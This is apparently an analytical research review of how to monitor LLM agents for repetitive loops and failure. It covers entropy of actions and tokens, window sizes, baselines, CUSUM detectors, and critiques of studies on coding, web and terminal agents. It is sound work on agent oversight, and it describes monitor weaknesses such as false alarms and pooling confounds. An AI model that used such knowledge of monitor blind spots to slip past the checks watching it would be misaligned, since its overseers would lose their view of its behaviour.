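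The correction also affects the size of a measured fall in entropy. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), which applied the correction to samples of five answers, notes that it cancels out when two samples contain the same number of different answers. But when an agent's actions narrow, the number of different actions falls. If it drops from eight in one window of 12 calls to two in a later window of 12, the correction drops from 0.42 to 0.06 bits, making the fall 0.36 bits larger than it would be uncorrected. A monitor should therefore correct both its baseline and its recent windows, or neither.

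The correction stops working when there are very many categories. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applied a version of it to a related measure that can never be negative, and got results as low as −3.17 bits when there were too few samples for the number of categories. A monitor that counts observations as part of the action can easily run into this problem, since nearly every call may be a new category.

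The formula also assumes that each action is independent of the previous one, which is rarely true of agents. De Gregorio, Sánchez and Toral (2023) show in *Entropy estimators for Markovian sequences* that dependence between neighbouring items adds further error. Consider an agent that uses two tools equally often overall but has a 90% chance of staying with the same tool on each call. Its long-run entropy is 1 bit, but it uses only one tool, and so scores 0, in about 31% of 12-call windows. If its choices were independent, this would happen in about 0.05% of windows. An agent that is working normally, reading several files and then making several edits, could therefore trigger many false alarms.

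### How long the window should be

A longer window reduces random error, but slowly. De Gregorio and colleagues note that the error typically shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the window must be four times as long to halve the error.

The delay, by contrast, grows almost in proportion to the window. Suppose an agent has been cycling through eight actions, which gives an entropy of about 3 bits, and then starts repeating a ninth. Entropy falls below 1.5 bits after nine repeats with a window of 12 calls, and after 37 repeats with a window of 48.

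The monitor also can't raise an alarm until its first windows fill. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a monitor for long conversations that used a window of 20 turns and ignored its first 20 readings. It couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, but the first change it was meant to detect came at turn 34.

The best window length depends on the length of the loop. With a short window, a monitor can quickly detect an agent that repeats one command, but a 12-call window contains no repeats if the agent is cycling through 15 different steps. A monitor could use both a short and a long window, though each adds its own false alarms.

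### What to compare a reading with

The simplest choice is a fixed threshold, such as raising an alarm whenever entropy falls below 1 bit. This would work poorly for an agent that does nearly everything through a single command-line tool, unless the monitor also examined the commands. A threshold that suits one model may fail on another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tuned one such rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it to two other models. On the first, the rule raised alarms in 11 of the 18 conversations that contained a change and in 6 of the 12 that did not. On the second, it raised alarms in 16 of the 18 and 3 of the 12.

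Comparing the agent with its own past avoids some of these problems. An agent that has used two tools from the start doesn't look unusual when it keeps using them. But an agent that was stuck from the beginning shows no drop in diversity, and a slow decline can go unnoticed if the baseline is continually updated with recent actions. A healthy agent's actions also become less diverse when it moves from exploring to carrying out a plan.

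Comparing the agent with successful runs at the same stage accounts for that normal narrowing. If successful agents usually drop to 1.5 bits by their fortieth call, the same drop in another agent is not a concern. But the step number is only a rough guide to the stage, because one agent may be finishing at step 40 while another is still looking for the bug.

The runs used for comparison also need to come from the same setup as the agent being monitored. Dubey calibrated a monitor on healthy runs of one small model, then used it on another model with matched tasks and tools. The monitor was barely better than chance at telling failing runs from healthy ones (AUROC 0.527), and it raised alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the second model raised the AUROC to 0.885.

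Policy entropy may also depend on the harness. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for testing agents, compared runs of the same model with different numbers of tool calls. In one harness, average uncertainty was highest in runs with a single call and lower in longer runs. In another, failed runs showed higher average uncertainty as the number of calls increased, up to a peak at about four calls.

Xu and colleagues use the strictest comparison. They replace one tool result and compare the model's next choice with the one it makes at the same step of the same task when given the genuine result. This isolates the effect of the replacement, but a monitor can't use this method on real work because there is no second run to compare with.

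### Deciding that a change is real

Entropy fluctuates during any run, so the monitor needs a rule for deciding when a fall is more than noise. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the aim as raising the alarm as soon as possible after a change while controlling false alarms.

Duan and colleagues use a Mann–Whitney test to compare recent policy entropy with baseline values from runs that didn't loop. The test pairs every recent value with every baseline value and counts how often the recent one is lower. If entropy hasn't changed, the recent value should be lower in about half of the pairs.

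Suppose the recent entropy values are 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4, and the baseline values are 1.3, 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.5. The recent value is lower in 14 of the 15 pairs. If all eight values came from the same distribution, a result at least this extreme would occur about 3.6% of the time. The test uses only the order of the values, so entropy doesn't need to follow a bell curve.

The calculation assumes that the values are independent, but readings from overlapping windows are not. Two neighbouring 12-call windows share 11 calls, so three low readings in a row may all reflect the same few actions. Using separate windows helps, but three of them require 36 calls. Repeating the test after every call also increases the chance of a false alarm. At a 5% significance level, 100 independent tests on an unchanged agent would produce about five.

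A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, is designed for repeated checking. It keeps a running total of how far the readings have fallen below normal:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − κ)

Here zₜ is how many standard deviations the latest reading is below the baseline, and κ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The total never goes below zero, so a long period of normal behaviour doesn't delay a later alarm. The monitor raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

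With an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, a single reading three standard deviations below normal raises the total to 2.5, and five readings at the normal level bring it back to zero. But if every reading is 1.5 standard deviations below normal, each one adds 1 and the fifth sets off the alarm. A rule that flagged any single reading two standard deviations below normal would react to the isolated dip and miss the lasting one.

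The threshold is hard to derive from theory. Classical methods often assume that normal behaviour is known or follows a simple distribution. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) considers this assumption impractical for the inputs and outputs of language models.

Dubey sets the threshold from data, using a CUSUM (cumulative sum) that tracks how poorly a simple model predicts the agent's next step. The method records the highest total in each of a set of healthy runs, then picks a threshold that only a chosen share of those runs exceed, such as 5%. The same approach would work for entropy. It also accounts for overlapping windows, because the healthy runs contain the same overlap. But it needs many healthy runs. With only 20, a 5% threshold depends almost entirely on the run with the highest total.

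A CUSUM can also track looping actions, as Chen and colleagues define them, instead of entropy. The monitor would record 1 for each looping action and 0 for every other call, and compare the total with what is normal for healthy runs. It would not have to wait for a window to fill, and it could catch scattered repeats like the server searches in CodeGym.

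## Do an agent's actions narrow before it gets stuck?

The research note by Duan and colleagues is the main evidence that narrowing starts before a loop and so could give advance warning. But it concerns the model's confidence rather than the variety of actions in the log.

### Growing confidence in terminal agents

Duan and colleagues report that command-line agents rarely recover once they start to loop, and usually keep looping until they run out of time or reach their output limit.

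Their action entropy reflects how widely the model spreads probability across possible tokens at each point in an action. A 90%/10% split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.47 bits, while a 99%/1% split has 0.08 bits.

The Mann–Whitney comparison described in the previous section showed recent values diverging from those of non-looping runs tens to hundreds of turns before the agent began to repeat itself. Duan and colleagues conclude that a loop results from a gradual collapse in entropy, which a harness can detect in time to act.

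A warning even ten turns ahead would be useful. They call the warning reliable, but their summary of the results doesn't give the false-alarm rate, the number of runs, the window length or the share of loops missed. Even if looping runs differ clearly from other runs, we can't tell from that difference how often a healthy run would set off the alarm.

Averaging across runs can also make sudden drops in entropy look like a gradual decline. Suppose entropy drops suddenly from 2 bits to 0.5 in each of ten runs, but the drop comes 100 turns before the loop in the first run, 90 in the second, and so on. The average would fall by 0.15 bits every ten turns. Plots of individual runs would show whether the decline is sudden or gradual, which matters for a monitor because a sudden drop is easier to detect.

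### What the interventions add

Duan and colleagues also tried to prevent loops in two ways. Adaptive temperature adjusts how random the model's choices are during the run, and summarisation replaces the agent's history with a shorter version. Both lowered the loop rate in both models:

| Model | No intervention | Adaptive temperature | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
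| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature removed about 40% of loops in the Qwen model but only 14% in Klear. Summarisation removed fewer loops in both models, but Duan and colleagues prefer it because it is more stable and better preserves the accuracy of strong models.

These results don't establish that the warning came early or helped. Pipis and colleagues found that more randomness reduced looping in reasoning models, so it might reduce looping in agents no matter when the harness applies it. A fair control would apply the same intervention equally often but at random moments. If the control prevented as many loops, using the entropy signal to time the intervention would have had no benefit.

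Other experiments found opposite effects. In the CodeGym tests described earlier, a higher temperature slightly increased Qwen3-8B's loop rate, and summarisation nearly doubled it. *TIDE* had four small models summarise their own histories on five tasks, and scores fell in 19 of the 20 model-task combinations.

Summarising an agent's history sometimes helps, and the benefit seems to come mostly from clearing the older turns rather than from the summary itself. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 over eight tasks with its full history, 68.8 with summaries, and 68.9 when the harness periodically deleted the older turns without summarising them.

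Clearing the history should help an agent that copies its own earlier actions and harm one that needs a record of what it has tried. The results may conflict because the terminal agents were mostly copying themselves, while the CodeGym agent mostly needed the record, but nobody has compared them directly.

### Confidence during the loop

*TIDE* links loops to overconfidence because average action entropy was much lower on loop steps than on all other steps.

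This shows that low entropy accompanies loops, but not whether entropy falls before a loop starts. *TIDE* counts only immediate repeats as loops, so it groups the first pass through a cycle with the non-loop steps. By the time a step counts as a loop step, the prompt already contains the same action and its result, so entropy may be low because the model can copy the earlier action.

An agent in a maze might be unsure which of two directions to take, pick one and hit a wall. If it then picks the same direction with near certainty, the analysis would record high entropy on the first attempt and low entropy on the second. The agent would look overconfident, though it was unsure when it first made the mistake.

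Researchers could answer the question with the same kind of recordings by comparing the first pass through cycles that became loops with the first pass through cycles that the agent then left. If entropy was already lower in the first group, the confidence came before the repetition. *TIDE* addresses a different objection, that loop steps have low entropy only because the agent has few actions to choose from. It points out that agents also loop when operating a computer screen, where they have many options, but this doesn't show whether the confidence or the repetition came first.

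### The order of events in reasoning text

The order is clearer in work on models that loop while writing out their reasoning, without taking actions. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan (a different Duan), Pang and colleagues (2026) gave models 700 problems designed to provoke loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. In their examples, entropy dropped abruptly towards zero when the loop began.

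Just before a model began repeating whole statements, its text contained unusually many words such as "But" and "Wait", which tend to appear where the model's prediction of the next word is uncertain. Its confidence therefore seems, if anything, to have been lower than usual shortly before it rose sharply, so a monitor designed to detect falling entropy would have given no warning.

The models' internal activations did give some warning. The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish looping from normal text by these activations, then tracked its score with a CUSUM detector. Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of loops early, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of the outputs that never looped.

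*Circular Reasoning* offers an explanation for the early signal. The researchers grouped sentences by their internal activations and found that the model returned to the same groups before it repeated any wording, so it was already repeating its reasoning in different words.

The same could be true of the terminal agents. Suppose an agent rewords a failed search for twenty turns and then repeats one version exactly. If the loop is counted from the first exact repeat, a signal that appeared at the first rewording would seem to predict the loop twenty turns ahead, when it actually detected a loop already under way. The signal would still be useful, because a check for identical calls would miss those twenty turns. How much of the lead reported by Duan and colleagues comes from this effect depends on when they count repetition as starting.

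A loop can also begin without any fall in entropy. *Escaping Mode Collapse in LLM Generation via Geometric Regulation* (2026) describes an experiment that held a model's next-token entropy constant as it wrote, by continually adjusting the temperature. Loops still appeared whenever entropy was held below a critical value. If agents behave the same way, one that starts a run with low entropy could get stuck without any drop for a monitor to detect. The monitor would need to compare the run's entropy with that of other runs.

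### Why most failures looked sudden

Cho and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about coding agents. They classified 1,292 of 1,329 failed SWE-agent runs (97%) as sudden failures, with no gradual decline beforehand. In a second set of coding runs, SWE-smith, every failure was sudden.

They measure replay fitness, the share of steps in a new run that fit a map built from earlier runs. The map shows which kinds of action can directly follow which. In a gradual failure, more and more steps would depart from the map.

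But steps almost never depart from it. Average fitness on new runs was at least 99.7% on every dataset, and fitness predicted failure no better than chance. An agent could alternate between the same edit and the same test a thousand times with perfect fitness, because both steps are normal for a coding agent. A measure this close to its maximum is unlikely to show a gradual decline, so the 97% is weak evidence that there was none.

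In the same SWE-agent data, the mix of actions in failed runs first diverged from that in successful runs 8.7% of the way through. Harder tasks might account for this early difference, but it still makes a sudden collapse less plausible.

Even if the 97% figure is right, it doesn't contradict Duan and colleagues, who used a different signal. An agent could alternate between edits and tests for fifty turns while the model assigned steadily higher probability to each edit. Action entropy would fall, but the map wouldn't show the change.

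The two studies also examined different events. Cho and colleagues sorted the failed SWE-agent runs into short runs (56%), which nearly always ended with the agent submitting a wrong answer, and long runs stuck in editing (44%). An agent that submits a wrong answer after a short run may never loop, so a warning sign for loops needn't appear. The models differed too, and a signal that precedes loops in Klear or Qwen3-Coder may not precede them in the models behind the SWE-agent runs.

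Confidence seems to be a poor early guide to failure in general. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested token entropy and other uncertainty measures with five open-weight models on difficult research questions. No measure had an average AUROC above 0.60 halfway through the runs, and all the averages were still below 0.70 when the runs were 90% complete.

They attribute this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require persistent web searching, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. If an agent drops a line of search, its earlier confidence in that line is a poor guide to whether its final answer is right. A looping agent doesn't change direction, so confidence might still predict loops better than it predicts wrong answers.

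A monitor with access only to the log may have to wait even longer. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) found that an agent's internal activations predicted its failure before features of its behaviour were similarly informative.

### Other reasons for narrowing

Behavioural entropy can appear to fall before a loop starts because the loop's first few repeated calls lower entropy before the loop is reported. Suppose an agent makes 12 different calls and then starts repeating a new one, and a rule reports a loop at the fifth identical call. Entropy over the last 12 calls is 3.58 bits before the repetition starts. By the fourth identical call, one step before the report, it has already dropped to 2.92 bits.

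Policy entropy has a similar problem, because a longer history can itself make a model more certain. Wan and colleagues measured how strongly models draw on each part of the prompt and found that, as the history grew, models drew increasingly on their own earlier responses, while the weight they gave to the environment's replies stayed about the same. In a maze task, a model matched each part of a new response to the corresponding part of its earlier ones, even when the responses differed.

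This could make any agent's actions more predictable as a run gets longer, whether or not it ends in a loop. If the windows just before loops tend to come late in long runs, and the baseline includes many early steps, entropy will look lower before loops simply because those windows come later. Coding agents also copy file names and commands from earlier in the prompt. Once the model has started writing a long file path, it assigns each remaining token a probability close to 1, which lowers the action's average entropy even if the choice of file was uncertain.

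In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, the model looped less often when some of its observations were wrong. Repetitive sequences were least likely when each reported state had a 40% chance of being wrong, at about 26% below the level with accurate reports, and became more common again with further noise. Varied results may have given the model less of a pattern to continue, or the false reports may have led it to try other things.

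Action diversity also varies with the stage of the task. Cho and colleagues measured the entropy of action types in three phases of each run. Entropy was lower in the last phase than in the first on eight of ten datasets, which include both successful and failed runs. The table shows the entropy in bits for five of these datasets.

| Dataset | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 1.83 | 1.55 | 1.69 |
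| SWE-smith (coding) | 2.17 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 1.46 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| WebArena (websites) | 1.42 | 1.24 | 1.60 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 2.10 | 1.85 | 2.28 |

On nine of the ten datasets, all except Mind2Web, entropy was lowest in the middle phase and then rose. In coding, the dip may occur because the agent first explores, then settles into a routine of edits and tests, and finally checks its work and submits it. A monitor that compares each agent with its own first steps would detect a drop in entropy in the middle of many ordinary runs.

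### A clean test of lead time

A clean test would have one model attempt the same task many times in the same harness, so that some attempts loop and others don't. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh et al., 2026) shows why the task has to be the same, using two coding tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only each task's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but 0.50 within either task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score.

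In the benchmarks Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, more than 99.93% of the comparisons behind the usual AUROC were between different tasks or models. When they compared only attempts by the same model at the same task, early failure monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55, where 0.50 is chance. A loop detector could likewise get a high AUROC from differences between tasks if some tasks both cause more loops and need fewer kinds of action.

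Researchers also have to fix the lead time in advance. If the test is for 20 turns' notice and a loop starts at turn 80, the detector may use only what happened up to turn 60. Researchers would compare its reading at that point with turn-60 readings from attempts that were still running at turn 80 and hadn't looped. *Last Step Matters* expresses time as a percentage of the run, which is fine for analysis but impossible for a monitor, because the run's length isn't known until it ends.

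Researchers should mark the start of a loop at the first action of the repeated cycle, even if the detection rule flags the loop only after several more repeats. They should also record when near-duplicate actions began, to distinguish predicting a loop from detecting one soon after it starts.

The turn number is only a rough guide to the stage of a task, so for coding it would be better to compare attempts that have reached the same point, such as having reproduced the bug but not yet fixed it. A similar problem arises in training, where a model's entropy should fall as it learns what works. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, treats a sustained fall as collapse only if the reward has also stopped improving. A test on agent runs could likewise separate falls in action diversity by whether the agent was still making progress.

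Researchers could test whether repeated text in the prompt explains the model's confidence by using the deletion method from the CodeGym experiments. They would take an agent's history from 20 turns before a loop, remove near-copies of earlier actions while keeping a note of their results, and recalculate the model's probabilities. If entropy returned to normal, the repeated text had probably lowered it. Low entropy could still be a useful warning, but it would have a simpler cause than a gradual collapse in the model's decision-making, and counting near-copies in the prompt might work just as well.

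The test should compare policy entropy, behavioural entropy and a count of repeated calls on the same windows, at several lead times. If behavioural entropy detects loops well as they start but does no better than chance 20 turns earlier, narrowing in the log accompanies loops but doesn't predict them. If policy entropy still does well at 20 turns, early warning is possible, but only for monitors with access to the model's probabilities.

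## Does narrowing predict failure across different tasks?

Failed runs are more repetitive than successful ones on some tasks and less repetitive on others. Coding agents that fail tend to return to the same kinds of action more often than those that succeed, but in a large set of web runs, successful agents did this more often. Run length and task difficulty probably explain much of these differences. One group of researchers treats a rise in variety, rather than a fall, as the sign of trouble.

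### Turning runs into action types

Cho and colleagues made the widest comparison, analysing twelve public datasets covering coding, web browsing, desktop and phone use, and customer service. Agents in these settings have different tools, so the researchers first reduced each message in a run to a short label. If a message contained a tool call, they used the tool's name. Otherwise, they looked for a tag naming the action, then for a command in a block of code. They labelled messages with none of these by sender and type of content.

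SWE-agent used 175 different commands in its 2,000 runs. Cho and colleagues grouped them into a few categories, such as searching, navigating, editing, executing and submitting. A short run might then be recorded as search, edit, execute, edit, execute, submit. For WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, the categories include clicking, typing and scrolling.

These labels leave out the arguments, so an agent that clicks ten different links gets the same ten labels as one that clicks a dead link ten times.

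The loop count is the number of "backedges" in a run, roughly the steps that return to a label that already appeared in the run. In the short coding run above, the second edit and the second execution would both count, although neither suggests that the agent is stuck.

### Loops in successful and failed runs

The table gives the average number of loops per run and three AUROCs. Each AUROC is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so a value below 0.5 means successful runs tend to score higher. Recurrence rate is the share of action pairs that match, and determinism is the share of those matches that belong to a repeated sequence.

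| Dataset | Loops, successful runs | Loops, failed runs | AUROC, loops | AUROC, recurrence rate | AUROC, determinism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 25.3 | 54.8 | 0.665 | 0.695 | 0.694 |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 43.6 | 60.7 | 0.654 | 0.662 | 0.643 |
| tau2-bench airline (customer service) | 17.1 | 21.5 | 0.664 | 0.511 | 0.338 |
| tau2-bench retail (customer service) | 20.3 | 21.0 | 0.537 | 0.574 | 0.471 |
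| tau2-bench telecom (customer service) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| WebArena (websites) | 9.9 | 6.4 | 0.289 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| AgentNet (desktop) | 28.1 | 21.0 | 0.314 | 0.548 | 0.487 |
| GUI-Odyssey (phone) | 12.0 | 9.1 | 0.362 | 0.223 | 0.296 |

The coding results fit the narrowing hypothesis, though the signal is modest. A failed SWE-agent run has more loops than a successful one about two-thirds of the time.

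On WebArena the relation is reversed and slightly stronger. A monitor that treated few loops as the warning sign there would have an AUROC of 0.711. But a monitor trained on SWE-agent to flag runs with many loops would mostly flag the wrong runs on WebArena.

Cho and colleagues suggest that loops on WebArena reflect productive exploration of complicated sites. That is plausible, but they don't test it, and there are more mundane explanations. Half of the WebArena runs have five steps or fewer, and an agent that gives up after a few clicks has little chance to repeat anything. The actions' arguments are also missing, so working through a series of pages can look like repeating "click".

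AgentNet and GUI-Odyssey should probably count for less. Cho and colleagues analyse them alongside the agent data, but both projects built their datasets mainly by recording people using computers and phones. A person who clicks a lot and finishes the task tells us little about how a stuck language model behaves. GUI-Odyssey also has only 249 failures among its 7,735 runs. The evidence for the reversal among actual agents therefore comes from WebArena.

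Different measures can also give opposite results within a single dataset. In the airline tasks, failed runs contain more loops, but less of their repetition falls into fixed sequences. On AgentNet, loops are associated with success, while a higher recurrence rate is very slightly associated with failure. Someone could therefore find or avoid a reversal between tasks by choosing a different measure.

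The entropy figures by phase, described in the previous section, show that runs narrow, but they don't show which runs fail because they pool successful and failed runs. The same table lists AUROCs of 0.705 for SWE-agent and 0.349 for the airline tasks, but nothing identifies the score behind them, so they don't establish another reversal. The drift column also contains a mistake. Its label defines drift as early entropy minus late entropy, yet it gives −0.15 for a fall from 1.83 to 1.69 bits.

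### Successful runs that narrow

Cho and colleagues got better evidence on timing by training a simple classifier on each dataset. The classifier gives each feature of a run a positive weight if the feature is associated with success and a negative weight if it is associated with failure.

On SWE-agent, higher entropy in the first half of a run (+0.215) and using more kinds of action (+0.217) were both associated with success. On SWE-smith, higher entropy in the second half was associated with failure (−0.190), and a growing tendency to repeat the same action was associated with success (+0.165).

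The apparently conflicting entropy weights would be consistent if successful coding runs start with a varied search and then settle on a fix. In that case, falling variety during a run would be, if anything, a mildly good sign on these two datasets, even though failed runs contain more loops in total. This interpretation is tentative because the weights depend on which other features the classifier includes, but a narrowing alarm would need falling variety to predict failure.

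Cho and colleagues also describe failed SWE-agent runs as chaotic. A map built from the failed runs has 25 states and 60 transitions, while one built from the successful runs has 9 states and 16 transitions. But there were about five times as many failed runs as successful ones, so rare steps had more chances to appear in them. In a separate count, the failed runs took 1,496 different paths through the action types and the successful runs took 275, so the two groups were about equally varied per run.

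Failure is fairly predictable from a log if a monitor can use more than repetition. A larger classifier was trained on each dataset, using the frequency of each action type, message length, the number of errors and how unusual the transitions were. Its AUROC on held-out runs ranged from 0.703 for SWE-smith to 0.941 for the telecom tasks. Successful and failed telecom runs had the same average number of loops, so something other than the number of loops must distinguish them.

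Some of that success comes from information that is available too late to be useful. On SWE-agent, the feature with the largest weight was whether the run ended with a submission. A baseline that used only simple statistics, such as length, entropy and the mix of actions, had an AUROC of 0.400 after 10% of a run, which is worse than guessing, and 0.677 at the halfway point.

The classifiers transfer reasonably well between similar settings. One trained on SWE-smith scored 0.715 on SWE-agent, compared with 0.780 for one trained on SWE-agent itself. In customer service, classifiers trained on one language model and tested on another averaged 0.786, compared with 0.877 when tested on the same model. But none of these tests trains a failure predictor on coding and applies it to websites, where the change in direction would make its predictions worse.

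### Loops as a measure of length

An agent has more chances to repeat itself in a longer run, whatever it is doing. This seems to explain much of the difference in the coding data.

Failed SWE-agent runs were 29 steps longer on average than successful ones, and they had 29.5 more loops. Failed SWE-smith runs were 18 steps longer and had 17.1 more loops. With so few action types, nearly every extra step returns to an earlier type, so the loop count is almost a step count. Length alone predicted failure on SWE-agent with an AUROC of 0.659, compared with 0.665 for the loop count.

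Dividing by run length doesn't fully correct for it. Cho and colleagues identified two groups of failed SWE-agent runs. Those stuck in editing averaged 99 steps and had a cycle rate of 0.924. The shorter runs, nearly all of which submitted a wrong answer, averaged 29 steps and had a cycle rate of 0.755. The difference in length alone could explain the difference in cycle rate. If the cycle rate is the share of steps that return to an earlier action type, and both groups used seven types, the expected rates are 1 − 7/99, or 0.93, and 1 − 7/29, or 0.76.

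Entropy and the recurrence rate have a similar weakness. Both correlated so strongly with run length (an absolute correlation above 0.8) that the researchers grouped all three as largely redundant.

Their argument that the signal is more than a stand-in for length is convincing for the full set of features. Structural features reached 0.790 on SWE-agent without length, and adding length made no difference. A smaller set based only on the sequence of labels, which included length, entropy, cycle rate and the number of action types, reached 0.757 in cross-validation. Variety therefore probably adds some predictive information beyond length in these runs, but much less than comparing 25 loops with 55 suggests.

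It is unclear whether run length also explains the reversal on WebArena. Fewer loops in failed runs would make sense if those runs were shorter. Cho and colleagues state that failed runs are longer on all their datasets, but they report the difference only for the two coding datasets.

### Difficulty

Run length is confounded with task difficulty, and controlling for difficulty can reverse the relationship between length and failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (April 2026) found that longer runs are associated with failure when all tasks are pooled, but that on the same task, the agents that succeed take more steps.

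Successful runs can be longer than failed runs on each task but shorter on average when the tasks are combined. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task ten times and succeeds nine times, taking 20 steps when it succeeds and 15 when it fails. It attempts a hard task ten times and succeeds once, taking 60 steps when it succeeds and 50 when it fails. Across all 20 runs, the successes average 24 steps and the failures 46.5, because most of the successes come from the easy task and most of the failures from the hard one.

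The same thing could happen with loops, since they correlate so closely with length. A monitor trained on the pooled runs would learn that repetition predicts failure. Applied to several attempts at one hard task, it would tend to stop the attempts most likely to succeed. The AUROCs in the table above all pool different tasks, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues showed how much of a predictor's apparent skill can come from this pooling.

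Combining results from different models also causes problems. *AlphaDiana* tested three models in several harnesses and had another model label the errors in failed attempts. One label, repetitive cycles, covers repeated reasoning, queries or actions that bring no new evidence or progress. The table shows how often this label appeared in failed attempts at HLE-Verifiable, a set of difficult questions, in two of the harnesses.

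| Model | OpenCode | ZeroClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 19.0% | 33.3% |
| Kimi | 16.2% | 24.4% |
| Qwen | 66.0% | 76.6% |
| All three pooled | 36.8% | 39.4% |

Every model repeated itself less in OpenCode than in ZeroClaw, by between 8 and 14 percentage points, but the pooled rates nearly hide this effect of the harness. They differ by less than three points because Qwen, by far the most repetitive model, made 100 of the 253 failed attempts in OpenCode and only 47 of the 218 in ZeroClaw.

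A single run can distort a pooled figure. In one group of 75 failed ZeroClaw runs, tool use made up 61.0% of all steps, but every tool call came from the same run. The average of the per-run shares was 1.3%. Average loop counts can be distorted in the same way, because one agent that repeats a command 500 times adds as many loops as 50 agents that each repeat one ten times.

### The lockbox correlation

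*Probing an Embodied LLM* reports one of the stronger links between repetition and failure. In a simulated version of its mechanical puzzle, the share of attempts containing a loop correlated with the success rate at −0.69.

The correlation compares groups of attempts rather than individual ones. The researchers gave GPT-4o false reports of its results at seven rates, from 0% to 60%, and ran three batches of ten attempts at each rate. With accurate reports, the agent solved the puzzle in 23.3% of attempts. At a false-report rate of 40%, it succeeded nearly three times as often and looped least. The false reports may have raised the success rate by reducing looping, or they may have helped in some other way and reduced looping as a side effect.

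Solving the puzzle can also reduce loops directly, by ending the attempt. Repeating a sequence of three actions is enough to count as a loop. An agent that chose among the four movable parts at random would do this in roughly three-quarters of 20-step attempts, but in fewer than one in ten eight-step attempts. In the physical version of the experiment, unsolved attempts ran to a limit of 20 steps. If the simulation had a similar limit, failed attempts would contain more loops than successful ones, even for an agent with no tendency to repeat itself.

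The researchers' interpretation could still be right, and they present loops only as a possible explanation. A fairer comparison would take every attempt that lasted at least, say, eight steps and check whether those with a repeat in the first eight were less likely to succeed later.

### An alarm for rising variety

Khanal and colleagues treat rising entropy, the opposite of narrowing, as a warning sign of failure. They ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and recorded a "meltdown" when the entropy of recent tool names was both high and rising.

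The threshold is an entropy of 1.711 bits over five calls. Five calls to three different tools can reach at most 1.52 bits, while five calls to four tools give 1.92, so the rule requires at least four different tools in five calls. The definition also requires a jump in entropy, which should separate meltdown from ordinary exploration, but the minimum jump is set to zero, so any rise is enough.

An agent can meet both conditions while working well. For example, it might read several files, then list a folder, read a file, edit it, run the tests and read the results. The last five calls use four different tools after a less varied stretch, so the rule would record a meltdown.

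On the longest tasks, which would take a person at least two hours, DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 had the highest meltdown rates, at 19% and 13%. They also completed the largest shares of the work. Most of the weaker models had rates of zero. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox, and suggest that strong models attempt ambitious strategies that sometimes spiral out of control, while weak ones follow shallow routines. Kimi K2.5 fits this pattern less well, since it was nearly as strong but had a rate of only 4%.

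A simpler explanation is that the strong models used more of the available tools. The proposed explanation also has the problem noted earlier, because its examples of spiralling include repeated calls to one tool, which this alarm would tend to miss.

Khanal and colleagues planned to label 50 pilot runs by hand and choose the "meltdown" thresholds that best matched the labels. But they left the labelling to future work, the table meant for the resulting precision and recall is blank, and the thresholds they used are not among the candidates in the plan. They derived those thresholds from 1,590 runs on short tasks instead. A "meltdown" is therefore a stretch of tool use that is more varied than usual for a short task, and nobody has shown that a person would call it incoherent.

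The rates don't show whether the flagged runs failed, either. DeepSeek V3 failed about 20% of the longest tasks and melted down in 19% of its runs, but the flagged runs could account for almost all of its failures or hardly any.

The harness also ended a run if the agent made the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, and it capped input size partly to catch stuck models. An agent in an exact loop would leave only a few low-entropy windows before the harness stopped it. Khanal and colleagues don't report how many runs ended this way, so their data can't show whether falling entropy would have been the better alarm.

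### Mixed signals from confidence

Policy entropy predicts failure no more consistently, and the direction of the relationship can differ within a single step. In *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?*, Grotov and Malykh (2026) wanted to predict failed actions by agents whose providers don't reveal the model's probabilities. They ran a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on text that a much larger agent had already written, and recorded the small model's uncertainty about each token. They then separated the agent's reasoning from the tool call that followed it.

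In a plot of this entropy for 500 coding runs, the small model was more uncertain than usual during the reasoning and less uncertain during the tool call when the action was going to fail. One possible reason is that a struggling agent deliberates at length and then copies an earlier call, which is easy to predict, but the study doesn't test that.

Averaging uncertainty over the whole step partly cancels the two signals. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, a predictor that used them separately had an AUROC of 0.76, while one that pooled them had 0.71. A monitor that averages the uncertainty of everything an agent writes will lose some information, and its average may rise or fall depending on how much the agent reasons before it acts.

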